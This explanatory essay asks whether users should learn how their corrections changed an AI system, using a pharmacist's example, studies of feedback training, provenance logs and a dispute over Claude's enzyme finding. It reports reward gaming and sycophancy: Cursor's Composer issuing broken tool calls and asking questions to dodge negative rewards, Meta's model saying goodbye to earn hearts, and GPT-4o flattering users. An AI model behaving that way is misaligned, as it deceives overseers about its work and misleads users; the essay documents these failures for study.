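# Should users be told how their corrections changed an AI system's future behaviour?

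## What a correction is and what a user could be told about it

Users often tell a company that its AI system got something wrong by pressing a thumbs-down button, rewriting a sentence, filing a report or objecting in the chat. Companies collect many of these signals and use some to train later versions of the same systems. One person's complaint may therefore change what other people read months later, but the person who complained rarely learns whether it did.

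Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can start the antibiotic clarithromycin. The chatbot wrongly answers that the combination is safe. Clarithromycin slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, and the build-up can cause serious muscle damage. The pharmacist types an explanation of why the answer is wrong and presses thumbs-down. The chatbot apologises and gives the right answer, and a message on the screen thanks her for her feedback.

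When a user corrects a chatbot and gets a better answer, very little about the system has changed yet. The chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, which now includes her correction. Someone who asks the same question from another account soon afterwards may well get the same wrong answer. Whether her correction ever affects the answers other people get depends on steps she cannot see.

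### The terms

A correction is any signal from a user that an output was wrong or unwanted, or of what it should have been. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a rating or a report, while companies infer implicit feedback from behaviour, for instance when a user keeps an edited version of a text or leaves a video early.

The pharmacist's thumbs-down is explicit feedback. Her typed objection is harder to classify, since she meant it for the conversation, and a company that later searched its chat logs for complaints would be inferring feedback from it. Such inferences can be wrong. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook for product designers, points out that people sometimes interact with an item to dismiss it or out of passing curiosity.

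The shared model is the trained model that serves all users. The company supplies examples or scores, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that its outputs become more like the examples or score higher. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments. In the usual method (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*), raters choose the better of two answers, the reward model learns to predict such choices, and its predictions then steer the training of the main model.

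Memory is information about one user that the product stores and supplies to the model in later sessions, without changing the shared model. OpenAI's help pages describe separate ChatGPT settings for whether conversations may be used to improve the company's models and for what the product stores about the user. For example, a memory that a user is a pharmacist who wants warnings about drug interactions could change her later chats without affecting anyone else's.

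### Four kinds of notice

The company could tell the pharmacist four different things about her correction, and each requires it to know more than the one before.

| Notice | What the pharmacist would read | What the company must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt notice | "We received your feedback." | That the correction arrived |
| Use notice | "A member of staff read your correction, and we added it to our training data." | What happened to this particular correction |
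| Group notice | "Many people reported wrong answers about drug interactions. We used the reports in training, and the new version makes fewer such errors in our tests." | That the reports went into the training, and how the old and new versions score on the same questions |
| Individual notice | "Because of your correction, the chatbot now warns people about taking clarithromycin with simvastatin." | How the model would have answered without her correction |

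A notice confirming that a correction was received is honest if it confirms only that. Many notices add "this helps us improve", but when the user clicks, nobody at the company knows whether the correction will help anything.

Time is also the difficulty with a use notice, because the company may take weeks or months to decide whether to discard a correction, store it, show it to staff or put it into training data. To report the outcome truthfully, the company has to track the correction throughout and still be able to reach the user at the end. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, removes the link between feedback and user ID before using the feedback, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. This protects the user but also makes it harder to message her later. A truthful use notice may also be unwelcome, since the company would sometimes have to tell the user that it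 discarded her correction.

Group notices have a near precedent. OpenAI trained reward models on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers and other labelled data, and Cooper and Zafiroglu cite its statement that these reward models made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. OpenAI made the claim in general terms and did not address it to the users who had sent the reports. Pooling many reports and comparing two models can support a claim about the reports as a group, but it can't show whether any one user's report made a difference.

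Pooled feedback can also make a system worse. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. A company that sent group notices only after improvements would give its users a one-sided picture of what their feedback does.

Telling a pharmacist that the model changed "because of your correction" is a causal claim. If forty other pharmacists reported the same pair of drugs in the same month, the model would probably have changed without any one of them. The claim would then be false for each pharmacist, even though their reports together caused the change. The new answer might also have come from a medical reference that the company added to its training data at the same time. To find out, the company would need to compare the model with one trained without her correction,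 which it does not ordinarily train.

None of this applies to memory, where the company can look up the stored note and show it to her. "We will remember that you want interaction warnings" describes one person's correction and its result, and the company can check that the note exists before it sends the message.

### What products tell people now

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 popular products with generative AI features as they stood around March 2025. Eight had no feedback mechanism for those features. The 32 that had one included ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and several eBay features.

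Most of the products that asked for feedback gave no indication of what would happen to it. A user could not tell whether the company would train the model for everyone or adjust results for her alone, or who would see what she had written. The researchers give no exact count because they were looking for design problems rather than measuring how common each one was. They also studied only free services in English, many from large companies with more design and legal staff than most, so products from smaller companies may well do worse.

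Some products did not even confirm that the feedback had gone through. Privacy disclaimers, where they existed, usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then. "Learn more" links mostly led to general policies that rarely explained how the company handled feedback.

In a second phase, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each judged the feedback tools of three products from a set of twelve against eleven criteria. One guiding question was whether a user could tell if future answers would change for her or for all users. The evaluators disliked phrases such as "your feedback will help improve the model" because they mention a benefit to the company but none to the user. A company that uses this phrase also promises a result from one piece of feedback when it knows only that the feedback has arrived.

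The third phase consisted of interviews with 13 American eBay users, aged 36 to 70, who tried a prototype feedback form. Some immediately saw how their feedback could help tune a model. Others thought it valuable in principle but doubted that product teams would read it or fix the problem. After using the prototype, participants said a form made specifically for generative AI made them more confident that the company paid attention, and several took the thank-you message as a sign that it would take their feedback seriously. But neither the form's design nor a thank-you message is evidence of what a company does with feedback.

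eBay had a stake in this research. It funded the two academic authors through a grant to their institute, employed the other two, and edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out. The academics planned, ran and analysed the user tests themselves. The arrangement casts little doubt on the finding that products are silent, which anyone can check by opening the feedback forms and which flatters nobody in the industry. It is a greater limitation for anyone who wants to know how feedback travels inside a company, since that is the sort of detail a confidentiality review removes.

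The interviewees' doubts are consistent with an earlier, larger survey. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 152 had sent OpenAI written comments through the feedback window. Only 11.2 per cent of those 152, about 17 people, reported any follow-up from the company, though most of them were satisfied with it. Of the 152, 47.4 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing, as people might if they had no way of finding out. The sample consisted of early adopters and does not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

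Help pages now supply some of what the feedback forms leave out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates an answer, the whole conversation "may be used to train our models", even if the user has opted out of training. Google says in *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* that specially trained teams review feedback, and in *What happens when you send feedback* that feedback on its notebook product helps to improve it "for everyone". These statements are about feedback in general, so a pharmacist who reads that OpenAI may train on her conversation still does not know whether it did.

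She also can't expect to find out by asking the chatbot. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published standing instructions for one version of Claude, allows the model to mention the thumbs-down button to people who seem unhappy with an answer. The instructions don't cover what happens after the click, and they direct the model to refer people with product questions to Anthropic's support site.

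### What design guidance asks for

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a project led from Microsoft, condensed 168 recommendations from industry and research into 18 guidelines for designers. Under Guideline 16, a system should either change at once or "convey how user actions will impact future behaviors". As an example of good practice, the paper cites a social network that told a user that hiding an advertisement would adjust the relevance of future ones.

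Microsoft has since turned the guideline into four patterns for designers, listed in *Convey the consequences of user actions*: tell people before they act, tell them after they act, remind them later and ask them to confirm, or explain the consequences in help pages. *Pattern 16A* recommends telling people beforehand when the stakes are high or the action can't easily be undone. *Pattern 16B* covers telling them afterwards, mainly when the stakes are low and the action is easy to undo. Both patterns ask designers to make clear whether an action affects one user or all users, and list vague or misleading expectations as a common pitfall.

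By these criteria, users should get an explanation before they click a thumbs-down that may add a whole conversation to a shared model's training data, because they can't easily undo training. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected gave no such explanation, and those with a disclaimer usually showed it only after the click.

Google PAIR gives more detail on wording, with five sample messages for an imaginary running app. They range from "Thanks for your feedback", which gives neither timing nor scope, to an announcement that the app has already updated the runner's recommendations. One in between is "Your next run recommendation won't include hills". Its companion page, *Let users give feedback*, advises designers to do more than thank users, partly because people who see a benefit are more likely to give feedback again.

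The message about hills is an individual notice, and the running app can send it truthfully because it is about to apply a filter to one runner's routes. The same is true of the advertisement in Guideline 16 and of Microsoft's example of a photo-tagging app, which shows a user who tags one person how the tag will affect other photos. In each case the product adapts quickly, to a single user, and in a way its makers can inspect. None of this is true of a chatbot that serves millions of people from one shared model.

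Google PAIR acknowledge that companies can almost never improve a model immediately, and that engineers may have to wait for more data or for the next version. They add that each further piece of feedback from the same user is likely to have less effect, and that the improvement may be too subtle for users to notice. They also mention "show less of this" buttons that only filter what appears on the screen, without changing the model. In such cases, they advise being clear about scope and timing. Of their five messages, the second is closest to a chatbot's situation. It thanks the runner and adds that feedback helps to improve future recommendations for everyone. It is also the vaguest of the five, apart from the one that only thanks the runner.

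Guideline 16 has less evidence behind it than its age might suggest. Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to find examples of the guidelines being followed or broken in 20 products. This showed that professionals could recognise the guidelines in real products, but it did not measure whether users were better off. Later experiments tested the guidelines on users, but *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) leaves out the one on Guideline 16 because it failed its manipulation check, which tests whether participants notice the difference the experimenters built in. Those experiments therefore could not settle whether people gain from hearing the consequences of their actions.

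### Which notice, for which correction

Whether users should be told depends on where the correction went and what the notice would say. If the pharmacist's correction went into memory, the company can show her the stored note, and there is little reason to withhold it. If it went towards the shared model, a receipt notice takes almost no effort. A use notice depends on the company's records, a group notice on its tests, and an individual notice on an estimate of what would have happened without her correction.

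A user who gives implicit feedback, for example by leaving a video early, doesn't mean to correct anything, and a notice about the effect might be how she first learns that the company draws conclusions from her behaviour. Corrections also differ in how much is at stake. A wrong answer about two medicines can injure a patient, so the pharmacist has a stronger reason to want to know what became of it than a user who found a reply too chatty. The question therefore has to be asked separately for explicit and implicit feedback, and for memory and the shared model. In each case, which of the four notices should the company send, and can it know enough to make that notice true?

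## How a correction reaches, or fails to reach, the model

If the company keeps the pharmacist's correction, it can store the message in memory for her alone or save it for the next round of training. In that round, engineers typically train a reward model and then use it to adjust the shared model. A few companies train continuously and turn each day's use into a new version within hours. The same message can be used in more than one of these ways, which differ in how much of it they preserve and in whether anyone could still trace it to her.

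### Memory for one user

To remember a correction, the product condenses what she wrote into a note under her account, which can lose detail. A note that she "wants interaction warnings" leaves out her explanation of why clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin. But the company doesn't turn the note into a score or mix it with other people's signals, and the note stays linked to her because the product needs that link to find it.

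Researchers also use memory to correct AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agents' weights stay frozen, and after a failed task the experimenters supply the correct sequence of actions, which they have already verified. A chatbot's memory usually has no such check and may store a user's mistaken objection as readily as the pharmacist's sound one, though the mistake affects only the person who made it.

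### Periodic training

A correction meant for the shared model usually has to wait for the next update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before each release, a company has to collect feedback, filter it, convert it into scores, combine those scores with others and test the result.

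*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps in detail. The researchers, at Meta, trained a model on "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. About one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the same difference corresponded to 5 per cent higher odds.

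Each answer was labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Such a system would lose both the pharmacist's thumbs-down and her explanation. The wrong answer about simvastatin would get the same 0 as the many sound answers that nobody reacted to.

**Filtering.** Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse. The Meta researchers tried removing these examples but saw little improvement, so they kept them and relied on a separate safety score later in training.

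Companies that use written feedback have a different problem, because much of it applies only to the person who wrote it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to judge whether complaints and corrections from real conversations should apply to every future user who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9 per cent. It rejected one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan. A human reviewer checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with 86 per cent.

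A single message can also contain both kinds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request. A requirement that every valid answer must meet changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement trains a second component, which decides whether the refinement suits a given task. The model learns nothing from unrelated or unclear parts. Suppose the pharmacist writes that the drug combination is dangerous, that she would like the warning in the first line, and that she now needs an email to the prescribing doctor. Under this method, only the warning about the drugs would become default behaviour, so a use notice reading "we trained on your message" would be true of only part of it.

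**Conversion into a score.** Meta's reward model reads up to ten turns of conversation and an answer, then outputs the probability *p* that the answer will receive a heart. Meta trained it on a million examples and over-represented answers with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the data. The training penalty is −log *p* for an answer that received a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for one that did not. If an answer received a heart, a prediction of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and 0.2 gives 1.61. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the total penalty.

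Raters usually compare two answers to the same question, whereas each heart concerns one answer in one conversation. This difference had little effect when Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, marked good or bad. The resulting reward model was about 3 per cent less accurate.

The finished model could predict hearts fairly well. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded it would probably help only with tone and style. The pharmacist's correction about a drug interaction is factual, so the model's score would reflect almost none of it.

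A correction also loses its link to the person who made it. Meta's researchers worked with de-identified conversations, and a reward model's weights combine the effects of a million examples without recording who each one came from.

**Mixing with other signals.** In the last stage of training, the main model writes four answers to each prompt, and training moves it towards the answer with the best score. The hearts affect the main model only through a number, which Meta combined with scores for helpfulness and safety. Those two scores came from reward models trained on the judgments of paid annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts varied.

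| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The 28 per cent gain is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. The gain for the moderate version is less certain. The researchers calculated that it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, and they treated every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

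The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a bubblier tone. The aggressive version also sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

Testing can also discard a good correction. Many developers use a model as a judge to compare old and new answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well such a judge recognises a fixed error. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to hard questions, for instance by removing the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts. A large model fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback pointing them out and 86.3 per cent without it. In 205 cases, only the answer written with feedback fixed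 the error, but the judge chose that answer just 54.6 per cent of the time.

In similar cases from real conversations the judge did worse, at 34 per cent. That figure is less reliable, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether the problem had been fixed. Even so, a company that relies on such a judge could train on a sound correction, get a better answer and then reject the new version.

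### Corrections without a button

A model can learn from the pharmacist's typed objection even if she never presses thumbs-down. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on the messages users send after its responses. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for one word.

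The method takes the model's original answer and computes how probable the model finds each word of it, once with the original prompt and once with the user's complaint added. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training signal for each word is

log (probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it).

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of "water" after "YES" from 0.4 to 0.1. The signal is then log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in that position, even without the complaint. Words that the complaint makes more probable receive a positive signal. In the pharmacist's case, the words describing the combination as safe should become less likely.

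The researchers trained several small open models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding. Replies unrelated to the previous answer produced almost no signal, so the method largely filters them out, but it does not separate honest corrections from attempts to manipulate the model.

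The conversations came from public collections in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. People who objected to OpenAI's models therefore helped change research copies of other developers' models. Those developers had no connection with these users and no way to notify them.

Users' thanks are a less reliable signal than their objections. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's attempts that a simulated user seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the customers could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change, so they had no way of knowing when a task had failed. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

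This experiment used simulated users and models that are tiny by current standards, but the difficulty does not depend on either. The pharmacist caught the error about simvastatin because of her training. A patient who asks the same question may thank the chatbot for the wrong answer, and if the company counts thanks as approval, his message pushes the model towards the error she corrected.

### Continuous training on live use

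Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on its users' behaviour while they work. The company's engineers published their accounts of this training before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026).

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the principle in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab is a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

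The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. A programmer who rejects a suggestion probably means that this piece of code is wrong, but her rejection also helps make the model offer fewer suggestions to everyone.

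By March 2026 the company had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Software in the editor turns what users do into signals, and the company collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint.
2. It condenses these into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
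3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and users' reactions to that version supply the data for the next cycle.

The speed keeps the data current, because reactions to an old checkpoint may concern behaviour that training has already changed. The engineers still call the signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches, so a programmer's complaint that an edit broke the login page becomes a small part of one batch.

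The engineers do not describe any way to trace a reward back to a user. Even if they could, the company would have to decide which version of the model a notice was about, because at five hours a cycle, the checkpoint that the user's complaint helped to train could be four versions old within a day.

In live tests of changes to Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates or the number of users, so outsiders can't tell how precise these figures are. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, and a model can draw fewer complaints either by doing better work or by attempting less of the work that people complain about.

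Composer did learn to attempt less. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. The company originally discarded every example with a broken call. A failed task normally brought a negative reward, but one with a broken call brought none, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

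The engineers found another flaw in how they scored edits. Bad edits lowered the reward but clarifying questions did not, so Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Users who complain about a careless edit presumably want a careful one, but for a time their complaints were training the model to avoid the edit altogether. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

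Feedback given in the editor can also end up in a different model. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5, a general model it built with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and Cursor's agents. Grok 4.5 also serves people in finance and law, so a notice about Composer alone would not tell programmers everything their behaviour had helped to change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

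In spring 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o. Its engineers had developed several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when they assessed it separately, and they combined them in one model.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that these users were more likely to come back daily. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the version, known internally as HH, felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going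 and to validate the user. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the version on the strength of the test results and user data.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

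That did not remove the problem entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The accounts of the cause differ. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later, fuller account, it said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. According to the newspaper, the teams that examined HH traced the fault to the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. To settle how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to compare HH with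 the same update trained without them, and none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

Few of the people who pressed thumbs-up probably wanted a chatbot that says a soggy cereal cafe has potential. One may have liked a clear explanation of a lease, and another a recipe that worked. If both answers also had a warm tone and the ratings came without reasons, training could reinforce the warmth along with, or instead of, what the users liked. Something similar happened with heart reactions at Meta. People gave them when saying goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving.

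A notice can therefore be false if it reports what voters wanted as what the update did. Suppose OpenAI had written to everyone who praised a clear answer before the April update, "Thanks to ratings like yours, ChatGPT now explains things more clearly." The company would have known what these people clicked, and perhaps why from their comments, but not that the new version flattered people, because it had no test for that. To write a true group notice, a company has to measure how the new version behaves, including in ways no voter mentioned.

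OpenAI told users little even about the April 2025 update as a whole. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well as large ones. In such notes, the company can describe how a version behaves, which it can test, without having to say whose votes caused that behaviour.

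## Records of where corrections went, and legal rights to see them

A use notice, unlike release notes, is about one person's correction, so the company has to be able to trace that correction. This requires a provenance record, which is a log of where a piece of data came from, on what terms, and which datasets and models it entered. If the company starts looking only when someone asks, it will often be too late, because filtering and mixing will already have separated the correction from the person who sent it.

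### What the record has to contain

The record begins with an identifier, which the company attaches to the correction when it arrives and to every excerpt later taken from it. The record also includes the terms that applied when the user submitted the correction, since the company may change its policy, or the user may change her settings, before the training run. It then lists the filters the correction passed, the dataset version it entered and the models trained on that version. The pharmacist's record might look like this, with invented names and dates.

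| Entry | The pharmacist's correction |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-7F31, received 3 March |
| Content | Thumbs-down, with a message saying that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin and asking for an email to the doctor |
| Terms | Training setting switched on; privacy policy of 1 February |
| Filters | Personal details removed; drug warning kept; request for an email discarded |
| Staff review | Reviewer confirmed the warning on 20 March |
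| Dataset | Medical corrections, version 14 |
| Models | Reward model 9, trained on version 14; chat model released 11 June, trained with scores from reward model 9 |

The company could then write, "A member of staff checked your warning about simvastatin, and we used it to train the version released on 11 June." A row of the table supports each part of that sentence. But a training run may use only a sample of a dataset, so the log should also record which examples the run processed, not just which dataset the engineers chose.

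The record shows that her message went into training, but it doesn't justify telling her that the chatbot changed "because of your correction". The new chatbot may still give the wrong answer, and no log shows how the model would have behaved without her message.

A company that separates feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does, could give the user a random code when she submits feedback and file the record under that code. She could then look up the result without the company having to keep her name with it. She would have to keep the code, though, and the text of her message might still identify her.

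### What researchers can trace from outside

Public records of training data mostly describe whole datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by AI and legal experts, traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these collections to teach models to follow instructions and behave as people want, and most corrections enter training at this same stage. The auditors' software summarises the results in short Data Provenance Cards that can be distributed with a dataset.

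The audit found that licence information on popular dataset-hosting sites had omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent. A developer who does not know a dataset's terms cannot tell its contributors that those terms were kept. Even a perfect card would be of limited use to the pharmacist, because it might show that a dataset contains users' complaints but not whether hers is among them.

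OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it at the Allen Institute for AI for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. About 1.7 million of the documents come from the last stage of training. The search has four main steps:

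1. The software finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. An index makes this fast by listing every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To score one, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and a lower product is better.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage. If more than ten contain the passage, it picks ten at random.
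4. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the user's question and the whole answer.

The second step favours rare words as well as long passages. Lower scores rank higher, so three tokens that each occur once in a million (10⁻¹⁸) rank above five that each occur once in a hundred (10⁻¹⁰). A phrase with two drug names would therefore tend to be kept. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the software keeps 23 passages and finishes the search in about 4.5 seconds.

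Suppose the institute had trained on the pharmacist's message, and the model now repeats a sentence from it exactly. OLMoTrace might show her message beside the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document should not be taken as a cause of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it, but she could easily conclude that she had taught the model this fact. The same sentence may appear in a drug leaflet and in the messages of forty other pharmacists, or the model may have put it together from things it learned elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, an OLMo model calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line of arithmetic appears in its training data. A model that had learned the formula could have written that line even if it had not been in the training data.

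A correction can also change a model without leaving any text to match. A thumbs-down has no words in it, and a typed correction may teach the model to give the same warning in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the source of code after only its variables and other identifiers were renamed. A method got full marks for listing the true source first and half marks for listing it second. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points below a rival method, because each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. It did better than the rival on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed identifier. These were preliminary tests on code, but a paraphrase of medical advice would break up a match in much the same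 way.

### Where the record breaks

A company that keeps its own log from the start doesn't have to match text later, but routine data processing can still make the log misleading. When engineers merge datasets, they usually remove near-duplicates. If 40 pharmacists sent almost the same correction and the software kept one copy, the company might tell the other 39 that it had discarded theirs. Although their copies would have been deleted, this would mislead them about whether their reports had counted, particularly if the company acted because of the number of complaints. To prevent this, the company would have to attach all 40 identifiers to the copy it kept.

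Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes, can hide a correction's influence. Engineers might give the pharmacist's message to a model, ask for a hundred practice questions about drug interactions, and train on the questions alone. The company could then truthfully say "we did not train on your message", although all the questions were generated from it. To avoid this, the company has to log her correction as the source of each question.

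A company cannot fully track a correction's effects on other companies' models. If a second developer trains a model on the chatbot's answers, that model may pick up the improved warning about simvastatin, but the developer receives only the text of the answers, with no record of the corrections behind them. The first company may not know this has happened. A use notice is therefore safer if it names the models it covers ("the version released on 11 June") than if it implies that it lists every model the correction affected.

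### The dispute over Claude's enzyme finding

In September 2026 a biologist suspected that unpublished research he had shared with a chatbot had influenced the chatbot's later work. Like the pharmacist, he had difficulty finding out where his material had gone, though he had shared research rather than a correction.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its repeated stretches of DNA resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, with what the company called "only high-level direction from our scientists".

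Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. The Irish Times republished the report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mestre considered Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

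Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biology team has no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports both sides' statements and quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, as saying, "Many of us know about these systems."

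The resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence that one came from the other. Earlier studies had already identified the central enzyme, and two groups who look closely at the DNA around it can notice the same repeats. But the main public evidence against Mestre's suspicion is a denial from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose if he were right. It is also unclear whether Anthropic meant only the models that ran the search or something broader, because it says in its help pages that it may train on the chats of consumers who allow it.

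A provenance record could show whether any of Mestre's conversations entered the training data of those models. If none did, training on them cannot explain the resemblance. If some did, the record would prove that they were used but not that they influenced the models, as in the pharmacist's case. Someone other than Anthropic would need to inspect the record, since the company would have written it. Mestre has already said he would stop using Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

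### What European law lets users find out

The European Union's main disclosure laws entitle a user to some of the information that a use notice would contain, but none of them requires a company to tell her how her correction changed a model.

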